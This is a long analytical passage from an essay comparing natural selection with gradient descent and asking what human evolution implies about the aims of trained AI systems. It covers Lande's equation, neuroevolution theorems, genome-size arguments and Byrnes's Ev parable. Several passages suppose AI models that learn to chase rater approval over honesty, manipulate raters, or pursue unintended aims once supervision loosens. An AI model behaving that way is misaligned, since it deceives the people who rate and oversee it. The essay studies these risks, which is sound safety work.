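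Gradient descent can have side effects, as selection does. The comparison above doesn't show them because it treated the limbs as if they were weights, while developers usually care about a network's behaviour, which depends on many weights at once. Take a network with two weights and two behaviours, *a* = *w*₁ and *b* = 0.8*w*₁ + 0.6*w*₂. Let training reward *a* with a slope of 0.1 and penalise *b* with a slope of −0.05, as before. With a learning rate of 1, a plain gradient step changes *w*₁ by 0.1 − 0.04 = 0.06 and *w*₂ by 0.6 × (−0.05) = −0.03. Behaviour *a* rises by 0.06, and behaviour *b* rises by 0.8 × 0.06 − 0.6 × 0.03 = 0.03, even though training penalises it.

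These numbers are the same as in the ape example. The two behaviours share a weight, as the two limbs share genes, so a network's behaviour can also increase for a while even though training penalises it.

### What *G* does to the step

The size of a plain gradient step depends on the units of measurement. If a biologist switches from metres to centimetres, every slope becomes 100 times smaller, because an extra centimetre of leg adds less fitness than an extra metre. A plain gradient step would then add a hundredth as many centimetres as it had added metres, so the real change in the leg would shrink 10,000-fold. Lande's equation avoids this problem because the variances in *G* grow 10,000-fold, which offsets the shrinkage.

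The statistician Shun'ichi Amari's natural gradient solves the same problem in machine learning. It measures the size of a step by how much the step changes a probability distribution, such as a network's predictions, rather than by how much it changes the parameters. To do this, it multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix. For traits that follow a bell curve with covariance *G*, the Fisher information about the average is the inverse of *G*. Inverting it gives *G*, so Lande's equation is a natural-gradient step.

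In *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, the evolutionary biologist Steven Frank (2025) also compares Lande's equation to Newton's method, which multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the landscape's curvature and so takes short steps where the slope changes quickly. This likeness is looser, because *G* depends on past selection and on which mutations happened to arise, and need not match that inverse. Near a peak, *G* does have some tendency to match it. In a model by the philosopher Daniel Grimmer, selection removes variation fastest in the directions where fitness curves down most sharply, so *G* shrinks most in those directions.

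Adam, a widely used method for training large networks, gives each weight its own step size, based on the size of that weight's recent gradients. Vanchurin thinks evolution might resemble plain gradient descent, the natural gradient or something like Adam, depending on how *G* relates to the random fluctuations in selection. Biologists have measured *G* in many species, but according to Vanchurin nobody has directly measured those fluctuations.

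### Random mutation as a gradient step

Lande's equation takes the gradient as given. It doesn't explain how trial and error can follow that gradient when mutations are random with respect to it and nothing calculates it.

Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, analyzed mutation and selection in a single neural network. Their procedure changes all the weights at once by small random amounts, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If the loss falls, it keeps the change. If the loss rises by Δ*L*, it keeps the change with probability *e*^(−Δ*L*/*T*), so a higher "temperature" *T* makes it more likely to accept a bad change. They proved that, as σ approaches zero, the average of many runs follows gradient descent with a learning rate of σ²/(2*T*). If the procedure never accepts a rise in the loss, the weights still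 move downhill on average, but their speed doesn't depend on how steep the slope is.

They then tested how small the mutations have to be. They trained a network with 90 weights to reproduce a sine wave and averaged 1,000 runs, then did the same with 7,489 weights and 100 runs. In both cases the average stayed close to gradient descent, and in the larger network it matched almost weight for weight. Individual runs scattered around the average. When they set the temperature above zero, single runs looked very little like gradient descent, although the average of 1,000 still did.

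The scatter gets worse as networks grow. By their formulas for the version that never accepts a rise, the random movement in one attempted mutation is √(π*n*) times the downhill movement, where *n* is the number of weights. That ratio is about 150 for their larger network and 56,000 for a network with a billion weights. The random part largely cancels over time while the downhill part adds up, but on a steady slope the downhill part takes about π*n* attempts to dominate, which is 24,000 for the first network and 3 billion for the second.

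This procedure has no population, and its temperature comes from physics. *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD* (Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic, 2023) starts instead from a model in population genetics, which John Gillespie and Allen Orr developed to describe how a species adapts after its environment changes. SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is the usual way of training networks, and each step uses the gradient on a small random batch of training examples. In the version of the model used by Kucharavy and his colleagues, a population tries random changes to its code and adopts the best. They proved that the chosen change approaches the gradient step on average as the population grows towards infinity and the changes become very small.

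The theorem assumes that each organism has one copy of its genome, selection is strong compared with chance, the landscape is smooth, and mutations are rare enough that each one spreads or disappears before the next arrives. It also assumes an infinite population, which matters most because random directions almost never point along the gradient when there are many weights. Kucharavy and colleagues give a formula for the chance that a random direction falls within a given angle of the gradient. For an angle of 45 degrees, the chance is 15% with three weights, 0.7% with ten, and less than one in 10¹⁶ with a hundred. A finite population can still improve, but very inefficiently. In a network with a billion weights, even the best of a million random changes would lower the loss only about 1/6,500 as much as a gradient step of the same length.

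The AI safety researcher Oliver Sourbut reached a similar result from simpler conditions. He assumes a genome made of continuous numbers, a fixed fitness for every genome, and tiny mutations that are equally likely in every direction. A parent produces one perfect copy and one mutant, and the fitter of the two is more likely to survive. On average, each change then points exactly along the fitness gradient. If mutations are more likely in some directions than others, as real ones are, the steps are biased. Sourbut also extends the result to populations in two ways. One resembles the rare-mutation condition above. The other lets many mutations spread at once, as long as the population keeps mixing its genes and the mutations don't change each other's effect on fitness.

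A critic objected that calling this an equivalence goes too far. In Sourbut's model each number in the genome varies independently, whereas in stochastic gradient descent the errors are correlated across weights because they come from the same batch. For example, a batch with too many pictures of cats pushes every weight involved in recognising cats at the same time. The critic also argued that the result was inevitable, because when mutations are tiny and have no preferred direction, only the slope can give the average step a direction.

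Both points seem right to me, and Sourbut accepts that he did not show the noise matches. He thinks the difference is unimportant for most purposes because the steps still point systematically along the slope. But the difference does matter for the question of aims.

### One equation for every learner

Frank goes further than any of these results and writes a single law for all learning:

Δθ = *Mf* + *b* + ξ.

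Here θ stands for traits or weights, *f* is the force (usually a slope), *M* is the metric that rescales it, *b* is the bias (any push that doesn't come from the current slope), and ξ is noise. The table shows how some familiar methods fit.

| Method | Force | Metric | Bias | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Selection gradient | *G* | Changes between parent and offspring | Chance in who reproduces |
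| Plain gradient descent | Gradient | Same for all weights | None | None |
| Stochastic gradient descent | Gradient on a batch | Same for all weights | None | Choice of batch |
| Newton's method | Gradient | Inverse curvature | None | None |
| Adam | Gradient on a batch | Separate for each weight | Momentum from earlier steps | Choice of batch |

The derivation resembles the one for Lande's equation, except that Frank doesn't assume that fitness follows a straight line. He fits the best straight line to the individuals' actual fitness, and the leftover errors drop out because they are uncorrelated with the traits. The result holds for any population because it assumes almost nothing, and Frank describes the law as a way of dividing change into parts rather than an empirical hypothesis.

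*Direct From Darwin* (Grimmer, 2026) criticizes Frank's law because it can sort the parts of an algorithm into categories but can't be used to determine whether any evolving population could carry out the algorithm. So Grimmer starts with a population that reproduces asexually and derives the algorithms from selection and mutation.

In his derivation, the variation in the population acts as the learning rate. The derivation follows the descendants of one individual, with each birth adding random mutations with variance μ². At first there is no variation, so selection can't move the average genome. The first generation of offspring has variance μ², so the average then moves by μ² times the slope of log fitness. The next generation has variance 2μ², so the average moves twice as far if the slope hasn't changed. The variance, and with it the learning rate, keeps growing until something limits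 it.

Grimmer follows only a random subset of the descendants, whose average differs by chance from the average of all the descendants. He calculates that, in one dimension, the variance of this random shift must equal μ² minus the change in the population's own variance. With this kind of noise, stochastic gradient descent faithfully simulates an evolving lineage, as do many approximations of Newton's method and the natural gradient. Adam does so only after he alters its momentum.

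Grimmer also uses the model to settle part of a disagreement between Ronald Fisher and Sewall Wright. Fisher thought large populations climb predictably toward higher fitness, whereas Wright thought chance in small groups was essential. Grimmer proves that both descriptions are correct when reproduction is asexual. The whole population changes predictably, while any one lineage within it takes gradient steps with random shifts. The proof also requires that an organism's fitness not depend on what others do, and that the variation be small compared with the scale on which the fitness landscape curves.

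### Where the likeness breaks

All of these results hold only for small steps, and mutations often aren't small. *ARHGAP11B*, a human gene that affects brain growth, arose when a single mutation duplicated a long stretch of DNA. A gradient describes only the slope at the current point, but a large mutation can land on the far side of a dip in fitness. Large mutations are also much less likely to help. Fisher showed in 1930 that about half of very small random mutations are beneficial. By his formula, when 100 traits matter, only about 16% of mutations help if they are a fifth as long as the distance to the peak, and about 2% help if they are two fifths as long. Engineers don't use infinitely small steps either. Kucharavy and colleagues cite evidence that large learning rates are critical to how well networks handle new data, so both evolution and ordinary training are some way from the limit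 in which the theorems hold.

Genetic drift, the change in a population due to luck in who survives and breeds, also differs from the noise in training. In a population with 10,000 breeding members, luck outweighs selection for any variant with an advantage below roughly 0.005%. Even a mutation with a 3% advantage has only about a 6% chance of spreading. A developer can reduce the noise in a gradient by using a larger batch, whereas selection can average only over the individuals that exist.

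Evolution and gradient descent differ most on traits that have no effect on success. Mutation keeps changing a gene whether or not anything depends on it. Our distant ancestors lost the ability to make vitamin C, probably because fruit supplied plenty and selection no longer removed broken copies of the gene. In a network, if changing the weights in a certain direction doesn't affect the output on any training example, the gradient and its noise are both zero in that direction on every batch. Stochastic gradient descent then leaves the weights where they were in that direction, unless the developers have added something like weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step.

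Noise does produce one apparent similarity between evolution and gradient descent. In experiments with self-copying computer programs, high mutation rates favoured broad, low peaks of fitness over tall, narrow ones, because mutated offspring on a broad peak still do well. Many researchers think the noise from batches likewise steers networks towards flat regions of the loss, and that this helps them handle new data. Kucharavy and colleagues doubt that flatness is what helps. They suggest that it mostly reflects redundancy, meaning that the network has several ways of recognising the same feature.

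Sex causes more trouble for the comparison, because it breaks up combinations of genes. Suppose mutation A and mutation B each reduce fitness by 1% alone but raise it by 5% together. In an asexual population, a lineage with both has a 5% advantage and can spread immediately. In a population that shuffles its genes freely, a carrier of A has B only as often as B occurs in the population. If B's frequency is 10%, A's average effect is

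0.1 × 6% − 0.9 × 1% = −0.3%,

since A adds 6% when B is present and costs 1% when it isn't. Selection removes A, and B for the same reason, unless they are already in more than one in seven genomes. The weights of a network stay together from step to step, so in this respect training is more like asexual reproduction. However, sex also lets useful mutations from different families end up in one descendant, whereas asexual lineages have to compete until one of them wins. This is why Sourbut can use gene mixing to save his result, while Grimmer needs to exclude sex.

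A population can also split into species that climb different fitness peaks, but a single training run produces one set of weights. Sourbut's model assumes that populations don't split. His critic expected a population spread over a network's loss landscape to break quickly into many separate groups, so he thought the model was a poor guide to selection on networks. Sourbut seems right that the formation of species matters little for predicting what one trained network will be like.

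Fitness that depends on other individuals matters much more for the human case. If a population has 20 males and 80 females, males have four times as many children on average as females, because every child has one parent of each sex. Parents of sons then have more grandchildren, so selection makes males more common until the sexes are equally common. The advantage of having sons depends on the current sex ratio, so selection is not optimizing a fixed function. If our ancestors became clever largely by competing with other clever people, the advantage of intelligence also depended on how intelligent everyone else was.

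Training on a fixed collection of text has nothing like this, since one model's success doesn't change another's loss. Training by self-play does have something like it, as when AlphaZero improved at chess by playing against itself. Sourbut suggests that natural selection may resemble gradient descent over short periods and self-play in a population over longer ones. If so, the mathematical likeness to gradient descent is weakest over the long period in which the human mind evolved.

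### How much one step can carry

Two methods that step in the same direction on average can still differ enormously in how much information they get per step. An animal's offspring count is a single number, however many genes contributed to it, while the gradient for a network with a billion weights contains a billion numbers, one for each weight.

Backpropagation calculates the gradient by working backwards through the network. It finds the slope for every weight with about three times the computation needed to calculate the loss once. In a network with a billion weights, getting the same result by changing one weight at a time would require calculating the loss a billion and one times.

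David MacKay's comparison of sexual and asexual reproduction shows how much selection can do with a single number, fitness. In his model, a genome has *n* positions, each either right or wrong, and the fitter half of each generation's offspring survive. Without sex, offspring differ from their parents by only a few mutations, so the average genome gains at most about one correct position per generation. With sex, offspring differ much more. If half the positions are correct and the genes are well mixed, the standard deviation in the number of correct positions is √*n*/2. Keeping the top half raises the average by 0.8 standard deviations, or about 0.4√*n*. For 100 million useful positions, the gain is about 4,000 correct positions per generation, which fits the rough figure of √*n* given earlier.

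A billion slopes can't contain more information than the batch that produced them. Suppose a batch holds a million words or parts of words, and the model already predicts well enough that each carries about two bits of surprise. Then the step can add at most about two million bits, however many weights the network has, and in practice it adds less. That ceiling is about 500 times MacKay's gain with sex and two million times his gain without it, although a correct position and a bit of text aren't quite the same unit. A training step also takes seconds, while a human generation takes 25 years.

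These figures weaken the inference from humans to AI in one respect, because selection had very little capacity to specify what a brain should want, while gradient descent has much more capacity to shape a network. But that capacity helps with aims only if the training examples contain the relevant information. If two aims would lead to the same output on a million words of text, those words contain no information about which aim the network has.

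### What a shared update rule licenses

Natural selection and gradient descent both improve what already exists through small changes, and neither can plan for future conditions. Selection can't preserve a harmful trait for its usefulness a thousand generations later, and gradient descent can't trade a higher loss now for better performance in situations that aren't in the training data. Selection therefore could not have prepared our ancestors' genes for contraception, and training doesn't correct errors that a network would make only after deployment. This part of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument holds without a theorem showing that the two processes are equivalent.

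Blind improvement of this kind can also produce complicated things in a reasonable time. Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, analyses a lock with 23 wheels of 26 letters each. Someone who spun all the wheels once a second would need about 10²⁵ years to find the right phrase by luck, but only about ten minutes if every correct letter stayed in place. The process works with a single lock, so it doesn't need a population or reproduction. Arthur's examples of it include natural selection, neural networks, long-lived plants that spread by cloning, and whole ecosystems. We can't infer much about a system's internal workings from its membership in such a broad category, since most members don't have aims.

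Two systems trained with the same update rule don't necessarily end up with the same goals, even when both use gradient descent. The rule Δ*w* = −η∇*L* can be used to fit a straight line through some points by adjusting two weights, or to train a chatbot, and only the chatbot could plausibly have goals. What a system ends up pursuing depends on what the rule adjusts, what it measures, what examples it uses and where it starts. Humans and AI systems differ in all of these.

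Whitelam and colleagues come close to stating a stronger reading of the theorems. They conclude that where their correspondence holds, the two methods produce the same networks, which will also generalise in the same way. On the stronger reading, if a company trained one network by gradient descent and an identical one by tiny mutations, with the same loss and examples, both should on average end up with the same aims. This counts against a common reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, that human aims diverged from fitness simply because selection works by trial and error. It doesn't support the idea that a network trained on text will end up like a brain that genes shaped for life on the savanna. It also covers only the limit of very small mutations, so it needs support from experiments on real models.

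The mathematics bears more directly on Soares's claim that aims are a free parameter. If two aims lead to identical behaviour in every situation that training covers, the slope between them is zero, and neither selection nor gradient descent favours either. But we can't tell from the equations how often two aims meet this condition. A developer who suspects that a network has confused two aims can add examples that separate them, whereas nobody was checking whether our ancestors wanted sugar or calories. Where no example separates two aims, a population can drift from one to the other, but a network keeps whichever aim its starting weights and earlier training led it to. The order in which a network learns things may therefore matter more than it did for our ancestors.

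## What a genome corresponds to: trained weights or training code

Selection and gradient descent change different things, even where they take the same step. Selection changes how common genes are, and the genes guide the growth of a brain that then learns for decades. Gradient descent changes a network's weights directly, and most AI systems keep the same weights once training ends. Forecasting AI from human history therefore requires first deciding which part of an AI system corresponds to the genome. People have given at least three answers, which lead to different forecasts.

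### Three ways to line up the two histories

Yudkowsky and Soares usually argue as if the genome corresponded to a network's weights, because natural selection adjusts the genome as gradient descent adjusts the weights. A human life then corresponds to the use of a network after training.

Byrnes has opposed this comparison since 2021, when he published *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*. He compares the genome to the code that programmers write to train a network. His example in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* is a program that learns to play the video game Pac-Man. There, the genome corresponds to the code that sets up the network, its learning rule and its reward function, the formula that scores its performance. Growing up corresponds to the training run, and an adult corresponds to the trained player. Evolution has only a minor counterpart, such as an automatic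 search over a few settings that the programmers left open. Pope's argument relies on much the same mapping.

Jacob Buckman, in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, also compares gradient descent to evolution, but he compares human learning to in-context learning, in which a model learns from the text in its prompt while its weights stay the same. He points out that gradient descent looks very unlike human learning. It needs far more text than anyone could read and a large dataset to add a skill, and adding one skill can ruin another. Evolution is also slow and can lose old abilities. A commenter gives the example of our ancestors losing the ability to breathe underwater. In-context learning, like human learning, can work from a handful of examples.

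| Proponents | Counterpart of the genome | Counterpart of lifetime learning | Sudden ability | Lost aims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Weights | Use of the trained network | Can appear in the course of ordinary training | Aims that scored well in training lead elsewhere in new situations |
| Byrnes and Pope | Training code and reward function | Training | Needs better training code, or learners that pass on what they learn | Depend on the reward function and the data, which developers choose |
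| Buckman | Weights | Learning within the prompt | Can appear after training, if a system learns enough from its prompt | Can emerge during a long task, while the weights stay fixed |

Buckman himself makes no forecast about sudden ability or lost aims, so those entries are only what his comparison implies.

Part of the disagreement is about how much of an adult mind the genes specify. The more they specify, the more a genome resembles a set of trained weights. In *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent*, CuriousApe11 (2023) asked on the forum LessWrong why people compare the two, since natural selection designed the brain's learning rule, whereas gradient descent is a learning rule. Byrnes agreed, but replied that some psychologists, including Steven Pinker, Cosmides and Tooby, give within-lifetime learning a smaller role. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares are closer to those psychologists'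 view.

Charlie Steiner replied that the best comparison also depends on what people build. Future systems might do a lot of meta-learning, or learning how to learn, and evolution could be a better guide to them than a human lifetime is.

### How much fits in a genome

A human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four letters, which takes two bits to encode, so the genome can hold at most about 6 billion bits, or about 750 megabytes. Yudkowsky and Soares give the same figure in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and add that a lot of the genome is repetitive junk. By common estimates, selection preserves only about a tenth of the sequence, which leaves about 75 megabytes for the whole body, including the brain.

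An adult brain has very roughly 100 trillion synapses, the junctions between neurons. Recording which of 86 billion neurons each synapse leads to takes about 36 bits, so a full list would need

100 trillion × 36 bits ≈ 450 terabytes.

That is 600,000 times what the genome can hold, and the list would still leave out the strength of each synapse. So human genes can't specify each connection in the brain. They supply rules for growing and adjusting connections, and experience determines much of the remaining detail.

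A genome is too small to list every connection in a large brain, but the roundworm *C. elegans* has a genome with ample room for its wiring. The worm has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses, so a list of its connections would fit in about 14 kilobytes, and its genome can hold 25 megabytes. The wiring is also much the same from one worm to the next. It is therefore reasonable to compare a worm's genome to a set of weights.

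Meta's 2024 language model Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights, which take up 810 gigabytes at the usual two bytes each. That is more than 1,000 times the capacity of the human genome. Buckman concedes that this difference in size counts against his mapping, and so does the fact that a model starts a conversation knowing far more than a newborn baby. A commenter answered that engineers use such large networks mainly because they are easier to train, and that the part of the network its performance depends on is probably much smaller.

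The genome is too large to compare well with training code. A minimal program for training a small language model takes about 600 lines, or perhaps 25 kilobytes, not counting the general-purpose software it relies on. The 75 megabytes of preserved human DNA are about 3,000 times larger than that program and about 11,000 times smaller than Llama's weights. Some of the extra information specifies the rest of the body, but some gives animals abilities they don't have to learn. A foal can stand within hours of birth, and newborn babies prefer to look at faces. In machine-learning terms, a brain starts training with some useful weights already set.

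These sizes favour Byrnes and Pope's mapping for most of what a human adult knows and wants. But they are consistent with a good deal of inborn structure, so they don't settle the dispute among psychologists.

### Wanting something nobody had a concept of

Genes can make an animal want something only if they can build a detector for it or for some sign of it. A receptor on the tongue can respond to sugar from birth, but no sense organ can detect fitness, because fitness is a fact about later generations.

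An adult brain can represent fitness, but genes have no obvious way to attach a desire to that representation. People learn the concept late, if at all, and the neurons that represent it presumably differ from person to person. Our ancestors lacked the concept, so a mutation that made people want whatever their brains represented as "fitness" would have had no effect on them, and selection could not have favoured it.

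Even the concept "sibling" is hard to encode in genes. People mostly avoid sex with siblings, but one cue for who counts as a sibling seems to be having grown up together. A mechanism that relies on this cue would also cause aversion between unrelated people who were raised together. Joseph Shepher tested this in 1971 with records from Israeli kibbutzim, where unrelated children of the same age lived together in children's houses. Of nearly 3,000 marriages, fewer than 20 were between people from the same group. Later interviews found that some people raised together had been attracted to each other anyway, so aversion may be only part of the explanation.

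A critic of the evolution argument concludes that evolution's failure to make humans want fitness is very weak evidence about AI. Perhaps no genome of reasonable size could make every adult want something so abstract, regardless of upbringing. But some possible brains would want it, and gradient descent adjusts something more like a brain than a genome.

A narrow genome explains well why people don't want fitness as such. It explains less about why they have so few children, because genes could have encoded a better substitute, such as a yearly craving to hold one's own newborn baby. That isn't much more abstract than a fear of snakes. Our ancestors probably lacked such a craving because sexual desire and affection for infants already led them to have and raise children. The change in people's surroundings is still needed to explain the fall in births.

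A language model has usually learned about honesty from human text before developers train it to be honest. Gradient descent can then adjust the weights that link the model's representation of honesty to its answers, whereas natural selection could never act on human concepts in this way.

But the model has probably also learned what people approve of, and training may reinforce aiming at approval instead of honesty. Suppose raters grade 1,000 answers and in 20 cases prefer a plausible falsehood to the truth. A model that aims at approval gets full marks on every answer, while one that aims at truth gets low marks on those 20. Gradient descent therefore favours the first model, even if both understand honesty perfectly. Understanding honesty makes it possible for a model to aim at it, but developers still need grades that favour that aim.

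### Two training runs on different data

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope argues that a forager's brain and a modern brain come from two training runs on different data, so we should expect them to turn out differently. Human brains learn throughout life, from rewards and from errors in predicting what they will sense. A forager's brain learned from life on the savanna, and a modern brain learns from life in a city. Pope therefore rejects the account people often give, in which selection trained humans on the savanna and then deployed them in cities, where they behave in ways that selection would not have favoured. He argues that no individual human went through both stages.

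Ice cream is a simple example. A modern child tastes it, the taste triggers a reward in the brain, and the child learns to want more. The child wants what those rewards taught it to want, and isn't misapplying a desire for nourishing food learned earlier as a forager. Demographers often find something similar with family size. Women who move to a low-fertility country as small children tend to have families about as small as the local ones, while those who move as adults keep more of the habits of the country they left.

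On this account, human history gives no example of the failure that worries AI developers, in which a single trained system behaves well on its training data and then badly on something new. Pope considers the gap between human values and fitness an easily predicted result of two levels of learning, one of which doesn't optimize for fitness.

Pope is right about individual brains, but the reward system, including the taste for sweetness, carries over from one environment to the other. It was shaped in one environment and is used in another. In Pope's mapping, the reward system corresponds to the reward functions that AI developers write, so the lesson for AI is that those functions may train the wrong behavior when the data change.

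Mowshowitz accepts the description for the sake of argument but does not find it reassuring. If everything depends on the inner learning process, he says, then a system's aims depend heavily on details of its data and training conditions, and developers will train more capable systems on new data with new methods.

Pope found this reply baffling, because he can't see where a system's aims would come from other than the data, conditions and learning rule that programmers choose. By the "inner optimizer" he meant the brain's basic learning process, whose closest counterpart in AI is ordinary training, not the mind that results from it. Mowshowitz agreed that he had partly confused the two, but he still wasn't reassured, because both men think that changing the data can greatly change a system's aims.

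Pope also offers a simplified principle that he thinks is nearly true: systems trained on rewards just do what they are trained to do. This sounds harmless when applied to AI, but it also predicts that people in cities will behave very differently from foragers, because their brains had different training. The principle can therefore hold for both AI and humans while only humans show a loss of the outer aim. Mowshowitz more or less accepts the principle but denies that it is harmless, because he expects a capable enough system to do drastic things even if nothing unusual has gone wrong.

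Pope's argument about control is stronger, since selection could not choose what anyone would learn in childhood. But developers who choose trillions of words of text can't read them all, and they don't know in advance which aims a model will learn from them. Mowshowitz's worry is still reasonable if we take it to be about what developers know rather than what they control.

Pope suggests that anyone who fears having built an inner learner like the one evolution built should look for a part of the system that updates itself about a billion times as often as the outer optimizer does. A commenter in a later discussion asked whether very long chains of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering, come close to meeting Pope's conditions. If each word counts as one step of learning, as Buckman's mapping suggests, a model that writes a million words between updates to its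 weights still falls short by a factor of a thousand. After training ends, however, the outer optimizer takes no steps, and the model can learn only through its notes and prompts.

### Ev and her 100,000-year absence

Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training, but he still expects AI systems to surprise their makers. He explains why with a story about Ev, a demigod who is a clever designer but not all-knowing.

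About 100,000 years ago, Ev designs human beings. She wants each of them to have about as much fitness as possible, given how everyone else behaves. She gives them a powerful learning algorithm and a set of innate drives, including pain that makes them avoid injury and a liking for sweet food that weakens when they are full. She tests groups of them in Africa and adjusts the settings until they do well. Then she leaves and doesn't look at them again until 2025.

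The drives Ev gave people still work when she returns, but people's lives would astonish her. Some care intensely about tattoos, or about where Jupiter is in the sky. Some dislike the drives she gave them and take Ozempic to change their appetite. She made people curious so that they would explore the land around them, but many spend their evenings exploring imaginary landscapes in video games. Byrnes sees a long drift towards things that satisfy the drives more directly than anything in Ev's tests did. Individuals often resist this, as Byrnes does in not wanting to try cocaine, but cultures seem to move that way over time. He worries that artificial companions will satisfy the drives behind friendship and love in the same way.

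Byrnes claims only that Ev would be surprised. He declines to say whether she would be pleased, because she is a fictional character and many different goals would have led her to the same design. If people replaced their DNA with some sturdier molecule, she might not mind, or she might be horrified. He therefore avoids the argument over whether humanity counts as a success by evolution's standard.

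In the story, Ev stands for AI programmers, a human lifetime of learning stands for training, and Ev's absence stands for a period when AI systems work things out on their own without people understanding or approving each step. Natural selection has no part in the story, and Byrnes assumes that the genes stay fixed after Ev leaves. The ancient DNA shows that this assumption is false of real humans, but that doesn't weaken the analogy. The remaining worry is that programmers could write every line of a reward function and still fail to foresee what a system will want once it can invent new options.

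Pope had already rejected attempts to put programmers in evolution's place, because evolution doesn't make decisions as they do. This objection is weaker against Ev, who does have reasons. But no such designer existed, so we can't learn from human history how well a careful one would have predicted the results. That history is evidence only of how far behaviour can change while innate drives stay much the same.

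One objection Byrnes answers is that Ev is rather stupid, since she could have predicted many of these surprises. He replies that some AI researchers are just as careless about the drives they propose, and names Yann LeCun, whose design he thinks would produce callous power-seeking. He also thinks the surprises look more predictable in hindsight than they were.

Another objection is that developers can test their systems before release, inspect their inner workings and supervise them, while Ev did none of this after she left. Byrnes doubts that tests can give much confidence. He has watched people all his life and can examine his own mind, yet he has very little idea what humanity will be like in the distant future. But he admits supervision during use would make a big difference.

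The story depends on Ev's absence. If she had come back once every 20 years, she would have made 5,000 visits. She could have seen contraceptives spreading and responded by strengthening people's desire for children. But by then many people would have been glad to have the pill and would have tried to stop her. Her visits would have helped only if she had also made people willing to accept changes.

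Byrnes suspects that a lot of optimism comes from how closely people currently supervise AI systems in many of their uses. He isn't reassured, because developers have a strong reason to loosen that supervision. A system that must wait for someone to understand and approve each idea can't get very far ahead of the people checking it.

### Why a wider channel might make things worse

Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It* describes several differences between natural selection and gradient descent and argues that these should make us less confident that AI will turn out kind. Humans value friendship and honesty partly because of how selection worked on one unusual primate, and AI developers aren't repeating that process.

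The argument starts from the genome's small size, which leaves little room for detailed instructions. Our ancestors did better if others saw them as good friends, and a simple way to make someone look like a good friend is to make them actually care about their friends. Similarly, genes can't contain a complete guide to lying, and people had to appear honest in many situations before they were clever enough to tell when a lie was safe. So selection sometimes produced people who really cared about honesty.

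Gradient descent can store a huge number of conversational patterns, so it needs such shortcuts less. It could produce a system that doesn't care about anyone but talks like a friend in every situation its training covered. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that you can learn to predict what drunk people will say without getting drunk.

They don't think that training AIs in an imitation of tribal life would solve the problem. They argue that if evolution restarted from something like a jellyfish, it almost certainly wouldn't produce human values again. Biologists are still guessing at why friendship evolved, so nobody knows which conditions to recreate. Lions also evolved in social groups, yet males routinely kill the cubs of other males.

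The argument about lying is weaker than the one about friendship because it doesn't account for what brains learn. Children start lying at around two or three and get better with practice, without any genetic guide. Genes could have made people want approval and left them to learn from experience when to lie. Timing supports the argument better, since a small child who lies badly gets caught. A language model, by contrast, is trained on text describing many successful lies before anyone starts to reward it for honesty.

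Yudkowsky and Soares also use the difference in capacity to guess why the language models of 2024 seemed shallower than people. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers of about four operations each, so it can perform only about 500 steps in sequence before producing a word. They suspect that such models make up for this limited depth with a vast store of memorized patterns. Newer models that reason at length get around the limit by using the text they have already generated, and Yudkowsky and Soares wrote in August 2025 that the gap with people was already smaller. They couldn't say whether it would close gradually or suddenly.

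In a footnote they allow that selection can sometimes discover deeper tricks than gradient descent, because it tries out different ways of building a whole organism, while gradient descent fills in the details of a fixed design. This is close to Byrnes's view that selection resembles the programmer's work. This difference also makes human evolution a less direct precedent for a leap in ability during a single training run, because the design doesn't change during the run.

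### Do the differences affect the moral?

In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue by Zack Davis, a pessimist named Doomimir tries to persuade an optimist named Simplicia that current methods can't produce a safe AI. He offers human evolution as evidence. She is disappointed because she hoped for evidence about AI. Doomimir grants that gradient descent and natural selection differ, but says the differences don't affect the moral he draws.

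Doomimir concludes that training a system on a reward does not generally make it pursue that reward. Simplicia asks why this doesn't also apply to ordinary successes, such as a network that learns the method for modular arithmetic (the kind used for hours on a clock) from example sums. Doomimir replies that such results depend on the particular training examples, new cases and search method. If you searched for the shortest program that got the right answers for all numbers up to some huge limit, it would probably work above the limit too, but he argues that this is no evidence about whether a mind will want what its trainers hoped.

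Simplicia accepts all this and says it supports her side. If the result depends on the details, then the differences between evolution and AI matter a great deal, and developers should study the details and choose their training accordingly. She argues that because selection gave such sparse feedback, it is unsurprising that the simplest solution was a strange collection of drives. Developers can supply billions of examples of exactly the output they want, which leaves much less room for strange solutions.

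She makes a similar case for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. Developers often subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model, so that training maximizes

average rating − *c* × KL,

where *c* sets the strength of the penalty. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(*p*/*q*) over the new model's answers, where *p* is the probability that the new model gives an answer and *q* is the probability that the original gave it. If the new model always gave an answer that the original gave one time in a billion, the divergence would be about 21. A trick for manipulating the raters would have to raise the average rating by more than 21*c* to be worth it. Simplicia thinks that a little steering of this kind is fairly safe as long as most of the model's ability comes from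 imitating people.

That condition has become harder to rely on. Developers of reasoning models use reinforcement learning to teach abilities as well as how to behave, often with a single score at the end of a task that takes thousands of words. Such a score is much closer to a count of offspring than to the dense feedback she describes.

Doomimir answers that the results look good to Simplicia because developers trained the models to look good, and that humans on the savanna would also have seemed devoted to fitness. Simplicia doubts it and thinks aliens studying those humans could have predicted that their descendants would care about sex, sugar and fun. Doomimir agrees that sensible aliens could have. He adds that they could also predict what today's chatbots will end up caring about, and he names three things for which there are no human words.

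Toward the end, their disagreement becomes more specific. Doomimir supposes that a good future requires getting 100 bits of an AI's goals right, which would happen by chance about once in 10³⁰ tries. He compares current methods to recovering Shakespeare's lost plays with a program that imitates the surviving ones. Simplicia asks how much it would matter if the reconstructed plays were only close to the originals. Gradient descent can easily learn 100 bits, so their disagreement is about whether the training examples contain the right ones and how bad it would be to get a few wrong.

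## Experiments on neural networks: does the optimizer matter, and do trained aims carry over?

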